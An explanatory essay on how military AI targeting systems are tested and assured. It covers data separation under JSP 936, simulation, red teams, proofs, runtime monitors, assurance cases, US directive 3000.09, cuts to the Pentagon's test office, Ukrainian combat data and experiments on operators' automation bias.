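JSP 936 requires developers to keep three datasets separate: one to train the model, one to decide when to stop training, and one that a separate team uses to check the result. Developers must also record where the data came from. With those records, an auditor can count how many images show each vehicle in each season and from each sensor, relabel a sample, and look for near-copies shared between the datasets. If half the images in the final check are near-copies of training images and the model gets all of those right, an overall score of 95 per cent means it got only 90 per cent of the other images right.

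When developers split a single collection of data into the three sets, JSP 936 recommends checking that each set has the same characteristics as the whole. This makes the sets comparable, but it also carries any shortcut in the collection over into the final check. Collecting the final set separately, with examples inside, on and beyond the edge of the intended conditions, is a better safeguard. JSP 936 recommends this "where possible" but does not require it. Even faultless data can't show which features the model has learned.

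A simulator lets testers put an ambulance in front of the weapon ten thousand times, in any weather, without endangering anyone, and they always know what each object is. After 100,000 independent runs without an error, the statistical upper limit on the error rate is 0.003 per cent, but that limit applies only to the simulated world. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for removing debris from orbit, with 20 formal requirements covering matters such as where to grip and how to avoid collisions. Tests on a physical rig exposed hardware limitations affecting requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

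Another weakness of artificial images is that they may look realistic to engineers but still be poor test material, because, as JSP 936 warns, a model may rely on different features from those a person would notice. The infrared experiments by Eker and colleagues support this, since their detector performed worse with artificial images from one AI method than with none. Testers can measure how far simulated results differ from real ones by running the same scenes in the simulator and on a range. If the classifier misses 2 per cent of vehicles in the simulator and 6 per cent on the range, they know roughly how far to correct the simulated figure for similar scenes, but a comparison made in the desert doesn't provide a correction for snow.

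Trials with the real weapon expose the targeting system to vibration, dirty lenses, overheating processors and faults that nobody thought to simulate. But they are slow and expensive, so there are seldom enough of them to show that the error rate is low. Test ranges also rarely have the mix of civilian traffic found in a town.

In most trials the targets behave as the testers arranged, but testers can also have an opposing team spend two weeks using nets, mud, heat covers and decoys to make the weapon miss vehicles or attack the wrong ones. If the team finds that a hot plate under a tarpaulin triggers a match nine times in ten, it has found a weakness that a thousand ordinary trials might have missed. Engineers can't use this result to estimate the error rate in combat, because the team was looking for failures and nobody knows how often an enemy will use the same trick. If the team finds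 no failures, the engineers know only that the weapon withstood this team, with its equipment, for two weeks.

### Proofs, monitors and retests

Some parts of a weapon are simple enough that engineers can prove mathematically how they will behave. Such a proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, while testing covers only a sample. Suppose the navigation system's estimate of a target's position is never wrong by more than *e* metres. If the software permits a strike only where the estimated position is at least *e* metres inside the boundary of the approved area, the target's true position must also be inside. Engineers can prove that no sequence of inputs makes the software break this rule. If *e* is 50 and jamming raises the error to 400 metres, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the weapon, so trials under jamming have to support the assumed error limit.

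Researchers can also prove some properties of neural networks. Farrell and colleagues give the example of an underwater inspection vehicle whose developers verified the networks that interpret its sonar images. Such a proof typically shows that small changes to one particular image cannot change the network's classification. It does not show that the classification is correct, or that the network will recognise a tank in another image, because nobody has mathematically defined everything that looks like a tank.

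A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates. The simplest version compares measurable conditions with the range covered in tests, so a weapon tested at radar angles of 15 to 30 degrees would stop searching at 45. A more ambitious version estimates how much each new image differs from the training data. The classifier's own score is a poor substitute for this estimate because it can be high even when the classifier is wrong, as with the combine harvester that scored 0.90 for "tank". On the debris-removal robot, monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. This is useful evidence that monitors work for known kinds of fault, but the faults that matter most in war may be ones that no engineer thought to introduce.

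A monitor's average performance can also mislead. Suppose a weapon encounters 100 unfamiliar objects and its classifier misidentifies 20. A monitor that flags 80 of the 100 as unfamiliar would prevent about 16 of those errors if its misses were unrelated to the classifier's. But it would prevent none if it missed the same 20 objects, which might happen if, perhaps, both mistook them for familiar vehicles. Testers therefore have to test the monitor and classifier together. They also have to check what the weapon does after an alarm, because a munition that breaks off its attack in the last second of its dive will still come down somewhere, whereas an inspection drone in a mine can fly back and land.

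After a software update, testers can run every stored recording through the old and new versions and examine each object whose label has changed. If the versions disagree on 60 objects out of 10,000, a person can check all 60 in an afternoon. This quickly finds new errors in the recorded conditions, but it can't test the weapon in whatever new conditions prompted the update. A recording also stops being an independent test once developers use it to correct the model.

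### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

Each of these methods supports a different claim about the weapon, and no single method is enough to justify using it. Engineers combine them in an assurance case, which, according to Richard and colleagues, consists of claims about what must hold for the system to be acceptable, evidence bearing on those claims, and an argument explaining why evidence from tests supports a claim about the system in use. Richard and colleagues warn that without a sound argument, claims and evidence give only an appearance of assurance.

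An imaginary loitering munition compares radar emissions with a stored library. A short assurance case might divide the claim "this weapon engages only air-defence radars in this area" as follows.

| Supporting claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The weapon strikes only inside the area | Proof of the boundary rule; navigation trials under jamming |
| It attacks only emissions that match its library | Recorded signals played to the receiver; flight trials against decoys |
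| During the mission, only enemy air-defence radars in the area will match the library (**weakest step**) | Intelligence survey of transmitters in the area |
| The warhead hits the transmitter that the weapon matched | Live firings, including at radars that switch off |
| The weapon in use has the same software and sensor as the one tested | Version records; retests after updates |

If all five claims are true, the main claim follows. The survey of transmitters is the weakest step because no test of the weapon can improve it. A civilian airport may operate a radar of the same type, a neutral ship may arrive with one on board, or the enemy may place a decoy transmitter beside a clinic. In each case the receiver would work correctly and the weapon would still hit the wrong object. The survey also starts going out of date as soon as analysts finish it. Repeating it shortly before launch would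 help, as would shortening the mission or restricting it to open sea.

A rough calculation shows why it is useful to look for the weakest step. Suppose an assessor thinks the survey has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong and each of the other four claims has a 2 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of the five is wrong is then at most 28 per cent. Halving the chance of error in all four of the other claims, which might take years of trials, would lower that maximum to 24 per cent, while halving it for the survey alone would lower the maximum to 18 per cent.

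The word "only" is also too strong for the evidence. Trials can support a low upper limit on the rate of false matches, so the developers should claim that limit and state where and when it applies. The main claim doesn't cover harm to an ambulance parked beside the radar, so a commander would need a separate claim about expected civilian harm, with its own evidence.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a 2025 proposal for US defence, describes an assurance case containing evidence that ranges from the origin of training data to cybersecurity tests, which the people responsible update while the system is in service. Someone still has to judge whether the case's argument is good enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions with stakeholders about certifying autonomous machinery, found no objective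 criteria that would guarantee the same verdict from different auditors. It also notes that companies could hide the inner part of a case to protect their intellectual property. For a weapon, that part might contain the tests a buyer most needs to see.

### What official rules demand

The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires rigorous verification and validation, and realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries". These must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated and keep each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must end the engagement or request the operator's input. The directive specifies no error rate or number of trials, but it puts a senior official in charge of the work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.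 It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Several kinds are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles, but they must still meet the testing requirements. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing requirements. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report waivers to Congress, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

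Changes after approval can require a new review if the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. The directive also requires data collection after the first operational tests and further testing of any later change to confirm that it has not degraded "critical safety features". Before the weapon is fielded, developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. These requirements partly conflict, because a correction that takes a day to write may take weeks to test properly.

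The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it and required annual reviews after that, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the update should extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other weapons, so that the same testing rules apply to it. A Senate committee has approved a proposal to write the directive's review process into law and to require records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the current rules work, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, according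 to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

JSP 936 covers data and methods in more detail than the American directive, but it doesn't specify an acceptable rate of false matches either. It requires a hazard analysis that includes failures in the data, and a model must go into use with information about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. If Britain adopts a foreign system, a responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. But the cover note calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development, and tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence still described JSP 936 as the main policy for military AI.

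NATO's guidance was less advanced when the British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936 in November 2024. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which the ministry planned to take into account in later editions of JSP 936.

### The Pentagon's test office after the cuts

The American directive relies heavily on the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The office oversees standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons, evaluates the weapons under its oversight, and directs data collection and retesting after the first operational tests. Congress created it in 1983, after rifle malfunctions in Vietnam and embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York air-defence gun, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, which campaigns against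 the cuts.

On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the deployment of weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published the results a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

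| | Before the cuts | Just after | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Posts for land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |

The office has recovered some of its posts but still has only about half as many as before the cuts. Its oversight list fell from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. GAO attributes the fall to several factors, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. There were about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts and almost six just after them. If the list had stayed the same length, there would have been just under four by January 2026.

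According to GAO, the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that troops may therefore receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* (2025) reports that the Pentagon also ended all of the Institute for Defense Analyses' work for the office. A year later, GAO reported that the office still relied on the institute's repository of test data, and raised the question of whether the Pentagon needs its own.

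These figures don't show how many autonomous weapons lost independent oversight. The directive still requires the armed services to test a weapon that is no longer on the list, but the service that wants the weapon would then judge its own tests. GAO also asks whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of programmes on the Pentagon's faster acquisition routes. Such oversight seems particularly important for drones with learned recognition, which armed forces are trying to buy quickly and update often.

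### Combat as evidence: Ukraine

Combat exposes targeting systems to conditions that no test office can fully reproduce, and the war in Ukraine does so on a very large scale. According to CSIS, Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone and hundreds of thousands of drones every month, and automatic target recognition is already routine. CSIS says that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission autonomously, although it also calls some Russian systems fully autonomous. A typical strike by a small piloted drone involves three to six people, and a commander decides whether to engage. Most results therefore reflect people and software working together, so they can't be used as error rates for the software alone.

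The records are also likely to be incomplete. A drone that dives on a vehicle normally destroys itself, leaving only the video it transmitted and whatever a second drone filmed. Jamming can cut the transmission, and recognition software is most useful when that happens.

Suppose 1,000 drones take off, 350 disappear on the way and 650 attack something. Other drones film 400 of the attacks, and analysts find that 360 of these hit the intended kind of target. The manufacturer could report a success rate of 90 per cent, although nobody knows what the other 250 drones hit. The rate for all 650 attacks could be anywhere from 55 per cent, if all 250 hit the wrong thing, to 94 per cent, if they all hit the right thing. Thousands more flights would not narrow this range if the same share of attacks went unfilmed.

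Who could record an error depends on the kind of error. When software overlooks a tank, the attacking unit may never find out, though the tank's crew may well have seen the drone pass. When a pilot rejects a false match, the error is recorded only if the software logs rejected matches. When a drone hits a farmer's lorry, villagers and later investigators may know, but the unit may have counted the lorry as a destroyed military vehicle. CSIS describes how Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, carries live drone video with AI analysis, but doesn't say who records the misses. Its claim that Russia is learning from every engagement goes further than its evidence, since a force can learn only from outcomes that somebody observes. CSIS recommends that American forces systematically analyse each mission afterwards, including where the system fails.

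Commanders could build a useful record by choosing one flight in fifty at random before take-off, so that outcomes do not influence the selection. They could record every object the software scored on those flights and have analysts label the objects without seeing the software's answers. This would reveal overlooked targets and false matches as well as hits, although flights lost to jamming would still leave gaps. The results would describe only one software version on one front, and would reveal little about the software's performance on civilian cars if few travelled there.

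### Testing AI agents for command posts

Validation is even harder for systems that choose their own steps, such as the AI agents for military command that Richard and colleagues examine in their August 2026 paper. Testers can mark a classifier's output for each image right or wrong, but they have to judge an agent's whole sequence of actions. If each of 50 steps has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, all 50 will be right only about 60 per cent of the time. The real figure could be higher if the agent detects and corrects its mistakes, or lower if it builds on them, and testing single steps would not show which.

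The agent may choose a source or tool that was not in the tests, or work with other agents added after certification. Richard and colleagues conclude that the argument linking test results to claims is the weakest part of an assurance case for such systems. Even if the results are accurate and the claims are clear, there may be little reason to think that the system in use will behave like the one tested.

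Documented practice does not support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. Narrower claims may be possible if the methods for testing them mature. Testers might establish whether an agent stays within a limited set of missions, whether its steps as well as its final answer are correct, or how much its results vary between identical runs. Software can also enforce some rules while the agent works. For instance, it might block the agent from proposing any target on a list of protected sites. Engineers could check this in much the same way as the boundary of a munition's search area, though they would also need to ensure that the list is complete.

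Some evidence about an agent can come only from use, so Richard and colleagues argue that commanders must keep renewing the decision to field it. They would introduce the agent in stages, watch for changes in its behaviour and goals, and measure its performance again at intervals. They base these conclusions on a review of documented practices and interviews with experts, not on trials of military agents, and armed forces may have better methods that they keep secret. The paper also does not establish whether operators can supervise such agents effectively. That would require experiments with people, and testers must establish how a system normally performs before operators can learn how far to rely on it.

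## What operators can learn to foresee through training

Two operators of the same drone can differ greatly in how well they foresee what it will strike. An operator who has watched it on the range for a month may know that it confuses covered trailers with rocket launchers, which someone who has only read the manual may not expect. Training can therefore make a weapon more predictable to its users without any change to the machine. Testers have to test the operators to measure this improvement.

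The first operator has a better mental model of the weapon, which is the picture of its behaviour that they use to predict what it will do next. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a paper on AI writing assistants, cites research that divides people's mental models of an AI agent into models of its overall behaviour, its knowledge of various topics and its behaviour in a single case. An operator might similarly know that a drone generally finds tanks, that it does poorly with vehicles under nets, and that it will probably match the lorry now on the screen.

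An operator with a good mental model of a system can have calibrated trust in it, relying on it where it works and not where it fails. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the idea comes from research on industrial automation, and trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If an operator trusts a trustworthy weapon because a salesman was persuasive, that trust isn't calibrated, since the salesman could also have persuaded them to trust an untrustworthy one.

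Too much trust leads to automation bias, which may have affected the Patriot crew in 2003. Automation bias causes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Too little trust leads to algorithm aversion, in which people reject output they had good reason to accept.

Trainers can measure whether users foresee a weapon's outputs, notice its failures and intervene in time. But users can't tell them how the weapon will behave in conditions where no one has seen it operate. For example, if nobody has flown a particular drone over snow, even the most experienced crew can only guess what it will do there.

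### Asking operators to predict the machine

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes two ways to check a user's mental model. In forward simulation, the user predicts the system's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the user changes the input to get a different output. For example, an operator might be asked to predict whether the weapon will match a particular lorry, and then to say what the lorry's driver could do to prevent the match.

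In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a forward simulation test in which 200 people looked at curves and predicted whether a simulated AI would assign each one to class A or class B. The AI's hidden rule was to assign a curve to A if one short stretch contained a peak and to B if it contained a valley. Coloured shading marked this stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's decision after each one, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

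Participants who saw accurate shading predicted 69 per cent of the decisions correctly, where guessing would give 50. They were split between people who predicted very well and people who stayed near chance. Only 14 of the 51 could name the rule afterwards. Baer and colleagues also found that some people described the wrong pattern even though they predicted accurately. This would be a warning sign in a weapon operator, because a wrong rule can fit every training scene and then fail on a new one.

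A similar test for a weapon could use 200 recorded scenes that the operators have never seen. They would predict whether the system will classify the object in each scene correctly, and the testers would compare these predictions with the system's actual classifications. In the invented results below, the system is right on 180 scenes and wrong on 20.

| | Operator who always trusts the system | Operator who has learned its weaknesses |
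|---|---|---|
| System errors foreseen | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| False warnings | 0 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| Predictions correct | 90% | 88% |

The second operator has the lower overall score but is the only one who could prevent a mistaken strike. Testers should therefore report foreseen errors and false warnings separately. They also need to include many system errors in the test, because 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent. To show that the training caused the result, they should compare trained operators with similar untrained people.

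### Experiments with aircraft and air strikes

Most experiments on military tasks measure whether people change their minds when a machine disagrees with them, which is easier to measure than whether they can foresee what it will do. The largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024), surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

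People who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time after receiving advice from an AI. The rate was 25 per cent among people with some background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence caused by a little knowledge. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make operators rely on it more than they should.

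That reading is plausible, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was correct about half the time. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct practice rounds out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. They could barely tell the aircraft apart, so they had little reason to stick with their first answers. Few participants were at the top of the knowledge scale, as only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

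*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The results below for AI advice come from the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
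|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer after correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful for judging automation bias, because people can make this error only when the advice is wrong. On this measure, which also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

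Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as evidence of algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The published rates don't support this well, because they appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Each cadet had five easier rounds and the AI gave advice in four-ninths of rounds, so about 524 easier rounds should have included advice. The rates are based on almost the same number, 516. If so, a cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

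The lower rate of automation bias is better supported, though it may not come from training. The cadets were much better than the public at recognising the aircraft, and five practice rounds allow only a rough adjustment for that skill. More of the cadets had studied science or engineering, and they took part three years later, after AI tools had become common. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause.

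They also describe the cadets as better calibrated, partly because cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. But this adviser was right no more often than the other one. The cadets were responding sensibly to a description, which is a useful habit if the description is true. The experiment couldn't show whether they would detect a false description from a system's behaviour.

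A third experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found aversion to AI, although many lawyers had expected automation bias. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real AI system that supports targeting decisions, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), by Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

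This result counts against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But willingness to approve a strike doesn't show whether an operator can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. If more detail makes people trust the AI as much as a human officer, that is an improvement only where the AI is as reliable as the officer. People may also be more careful in an experiment than after months of approving targets. Shereshevsky urges caution because this is a single study.

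### Explanations, confidence displays and practice

To reject wrong outputs, operators need some way to recognise them. One option is to show the reasoning behind each recommendation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated adviser recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an aid whose accuracy falls below 70 to 75 per cent can leave people worse off than having none, so this adviser was close to that threshold.

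For half the missions, the display also showed which environmental factors the adviser had considered and how they affected each vehicle. With this information, students were better at telling good advice from bad, decided faster and found the work less demanding. A later paper on the same task, *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, puts this effect in earlier experiments at 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium.

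However, Tatasciore and colleagues note that the benefit in two of their earlier studies came more from accepting correct advice than from rejecting wrong advice. They also cite a study by another team in which more information made people worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. A weapon's supervisor most needs to reject wrong output, so an average improvement could hide a failure in the cases that kill civilians.

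Showing the adviser's confidence helped less. About half the students also saw whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When confidence was low, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, and the display brought no overall gain. Similarly, many pilots in an older experiment always disagreed with low-confidence advice about ice on the aircraft.

High AI confidence can also make people check less carefully. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people generally gave AI predictions too little weight but put in less effort when the AI was confident. Experts can have similar problems. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions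 too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although both came partly from the same image. A drone operator who sees a launcher in a blurred picture, and then gets the same identification from the software, may likewise count the same image as evidence twice.

Warnings and examples given before use have had modest effects. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in Britain to judge how far they could trust an AI that assessed photographs of moles for skin cancer. Some first saw examples of confident predictions, some saw unconfident ones, and some saw both. None of these examples measurably improved their judgement. A further group also learned that blurring or rotating a photograph could change the AI's answer. Only this warning had a detectable effect on people's judgement, and only on some measures.

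Participants were also no better calibrated after 15 cases than at the start, but nobody told them which predictions had been correct, so they had little to learn from. In the curve experiment, participants saw the AI's decision after every practice trial, and those with accurate shading were predicting better than chance by the seventh. Neither experiment involved soldiers or weapons, but together they suggest that trainers should give operators the correct answers after each exercise, including for cases in which the machine was wrong and the operator didn't notice.

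Some older research supports having operators practise with failures. Kahn and colleagues quote a review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Trainers could therefore insert faults into a simulator. If they insert too many, though, operators may learn to reject good outputs, so operators should also practise at something like the real failure rate.

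### Little time and few failures

An operator who foresees an error still needs time to stop the strike. Suppose a munition takes 12 seconds from match to impact and can't respond to commands in the last three. The operator has nine seconds to notice the match, look at the picture, decide and press the button. If two munitions find matches at the same moment, the operator has four and a half seconds for each. Trainers can use a simulator to count how many stop commands arrive in time. If most arrive late, more practice may help a little, but a slower weapon or fewer weapons per operator would help more.

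The West Point experiment is weak evidence about this task because cadets had to answer in every round, whereas the supervisor of an autonomous weapon has to interrupt a process that otherwise continues. Failing to interrupt it is an error of omission, which Kahn and colleagues note their design couldn't measure. Working in a team isn't a sure remedy. The Modern War Institute describes an experiment in which flight crews with automated cues followed wrong cues more often, and talked less with each other before deciding, than crews with a paper checklist.

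Operators get less practice in catching a system's errors as the system becomes more reliable. If a system errs once in 1,000 engagements, an operator who sees 500 in training has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing an error. Operators who rarely see errors may then become less vigilant. Suppose one system errs in 5 per cent of engagements and its operators catch 80 per cent of the errors. A better system errs in only 1 per cent, but its operators have come to expect success and catch only 20 per cent of the errors. The better system makes one-fifth as many errors, but the share of engagements with an uncaught error falls only from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

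When a classifier is updated, experience with the old version can make an operator worse at predicting its errors than a newcomer. Suppose the old and new versions each make 10 errors on the same 200 scenes, but only two of those errors are the same. An operator who has memorised the old version's errors and expects them again will foresee two of the new version's errors, miss eight and give eight false warnings, so 184 of the 200 predictions (92 per cent) will be correct. A newcomer who trusted the classifier every time would be correct in 95 per cent of cases. Because the two versions are equally accurate, the experienced operator could not tell from the accuracy figure that they needed to learn the errors again.

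The experiments with aircraft, curves, moles and uncrewed vehicles all kept the system's behaviour fixed, so they don't measure how quickly people unlearn an old version's behaviour. Armed forces could measure this with little extra work, because engineers who compare two versions on stored recordings already produce a list of the objects whose labels have changed. Before using the new version, operators could predict its output on those objects, and those who still expect the old errors would need retraining. A force that updates its software every week would need to repeat the test every week, which may be a reason to update less often.

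### Commanders who do not operate the weapon

The commander who chooses the search area, duration and type of target may never see the operator's screen. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes between cooperative tasks, in which people can decide case by case whether to use a system's advice, and delegated tasks such as autonomous driving, in which they have to trust the system as a whole or not at all. Launching an autonomous weapon is a delegated task, so experiments on advice apply only loosely to commanders, who can't reject a match made an hour after launch.

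*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that as machines become more autonomous, the human role moves from control to command. Its model is mission command, in which leaders state their intent and the acceptable risk, then trust subordinates to work out the details. It stresses that this trust depends on competence and a shared understanding of the problem.

The comparison is weak for a target classifier. A lieutenant who knows why the colonel wants a bridge destroyed can hold back when refugees start crossing it. A classifier has a threshold and a list of classes, and nobody can explain the mission's purpose to it. Its commander has to anticipate the refugees when setting limits on the weapon's use, or rely on someone else to call off the strike.

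Training for commanders should therefore deal with whole missions. One test could give them ten plans, each with an area, a time of day and a threshold. For each plan, they would give a range that they are 90 per cent sure will contain the number of false matches. The testers would then run the classifier on recordings from those areas and count the false matches. If a commander's ranges contain the true number only five times out of ten, they are almost certainly too narrow, because someone whose ranges were right 90 per cent of the time would score five or lower only about once in 600 tests. Many of the mistakes would probably come from forgetting how rare real targets are, which a trainer can correct with a little arithmetic.

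### Simple rules and learned recognition

Training is probably enough for operators to foresee what some weapons will do. If a ship's gun engages anything that is fast, approaching and on course to hit the ship, an instructor can teach the whole rule in a morning. The crew can then predict how the gun will respond to an aircraft that didn't exist when they trained, as long as they know its speed and course. They can predict beyond the tested conditions because they know the rule itself and not just examples of its results. A crew can therefore reach the "functional understanding" of such a gun that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, described to the GGE in March 2026 as a key component of meaningful human control (Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026)).

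Even here, someone has to teach the rule explicitly. In the curve experiment, the rule was as simple as "peak or valley" and shading showed participants where to look, but most still couldn't name the rule after 40 trials. Users also need to know what will satisfy the rule in a particular place. The Patriot's criteria were written down, but its crew had trained on generic threats and didn't know how closely a returning Tornado would resemble one.

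Instructors have no complete rule to teach for learned recognition, so operators have to generalise from examples, and they may do so differently from the machine. Shaya's radar network identified vehicles on sandstone and bare soil but got most vehicles wrong in new scenes. An operator who had watched it succeed would naturally have expected it to recognise the same vehicles beside a factory, as a person could. More practice on sandstone would only have made the operator more confident in this mistaken forecast.

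Training for such weapons is still worthwhile. Operators can learn which objects the classifier tends to confuse within the tested conditions, and they can at least learn to recognise when they have no basis for a forecast beyond them. Trainers could add scenes from untested terrain, seasons and sensor angles to the prediction test and count "do not use" as the correct answer for these scenes, even when the classifier happens to be right. An operator who passes would know, for example, not to launch the drone in snow if the classifier has not been tested in snow.

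## What can be inspected in a targeting system

Operators in training mostly see a classifier's outputs, but a developer can open the training images, a lawyer can ask for the list of classes, and an investigator can replay the image that triggered a strike.

Four terms describe this kind of access, and people often use them interchangeably. A system is transparent if the people who must judge it can inspect it. It is explainable if someone can give the reasons for a particular output in a form a person can understand and check. It is traceable if records allow someone to reconstruct the data, design decisions and events behind an output. Writers use "interpretable" in several ways, but in the narrower sense a model is interpretable only if a person can follow its actual workings without a separate explanation.

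A weapon can have one of these properties and lack the others. A ship's gun that fires at anything "fast, closing and on course to hit the ship" follows an interpretable rule, but the gun is not transparent to outsiders if the navy keeps that rule secret. A drone's strikes are traceable if it stores every image, score and software version, even if nobody can explain why its classifier gave a certain truck a high score. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) argues that audits can provide oversight without transparency or explainability, though both make an audit more effective.

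### Who needs to see what

Whether a system is transparent depends on who is looking, what they want to know and when they need to know it.

| Person | When they look | What they need to know | Most useful material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | During design and after errors | Why the model makes an error and how to remove it | Training data, the model itself |
| Legal reviewer | Before the state adopts or changes the weapon | What it is liable to match, and in which conditions | Class definitions, labels, test records |
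| Operator | Before launch and during the mission | Whether it will work here and whether to stop it | Known weaknesses, a clear display |
| Investigator | After a strike | What happened and which decision led to it | Engagement logs, version records |
| Public | Usually long afterwards, if ever | What the state lets machines attack and whom they have harmed | Published policies and casualty findings |

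In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan (2025) distinguishes internal transparency, which is openness towards a military's own personnel, from external transparency, which is openness towards other states or outside bodies. She finds that armed forces are more willing to commit to internal transparency, and that it is unclear how much they would share even with allies. The draft treaty elements in the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) fit this pattern. They call for "understandable human-machine interfaces" and effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents, neither of which would disclose anything to outsiders. Article 36 asks for more, including that states be transparent about the AI targeting functions they use and any harm these cause.

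Explanations are also more useful to some of these people than to others. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that they mainly help designers and those who troubleshoot unexpected behaviour. Operators need to know when a weapon works and when it doesn't, which they can learn in training without learning why. He also warns that an explainable system may seem less prone to mistakes than it is. His argument about operators is convincing for someone who has nine seconds to stop a strike, but less so for a commander planning to use the weapon where it hasn't been tested, because nobody has yet seen when it works there. An explanation could help that commander, but only if it is correct.

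### The records behind a mistaken strike

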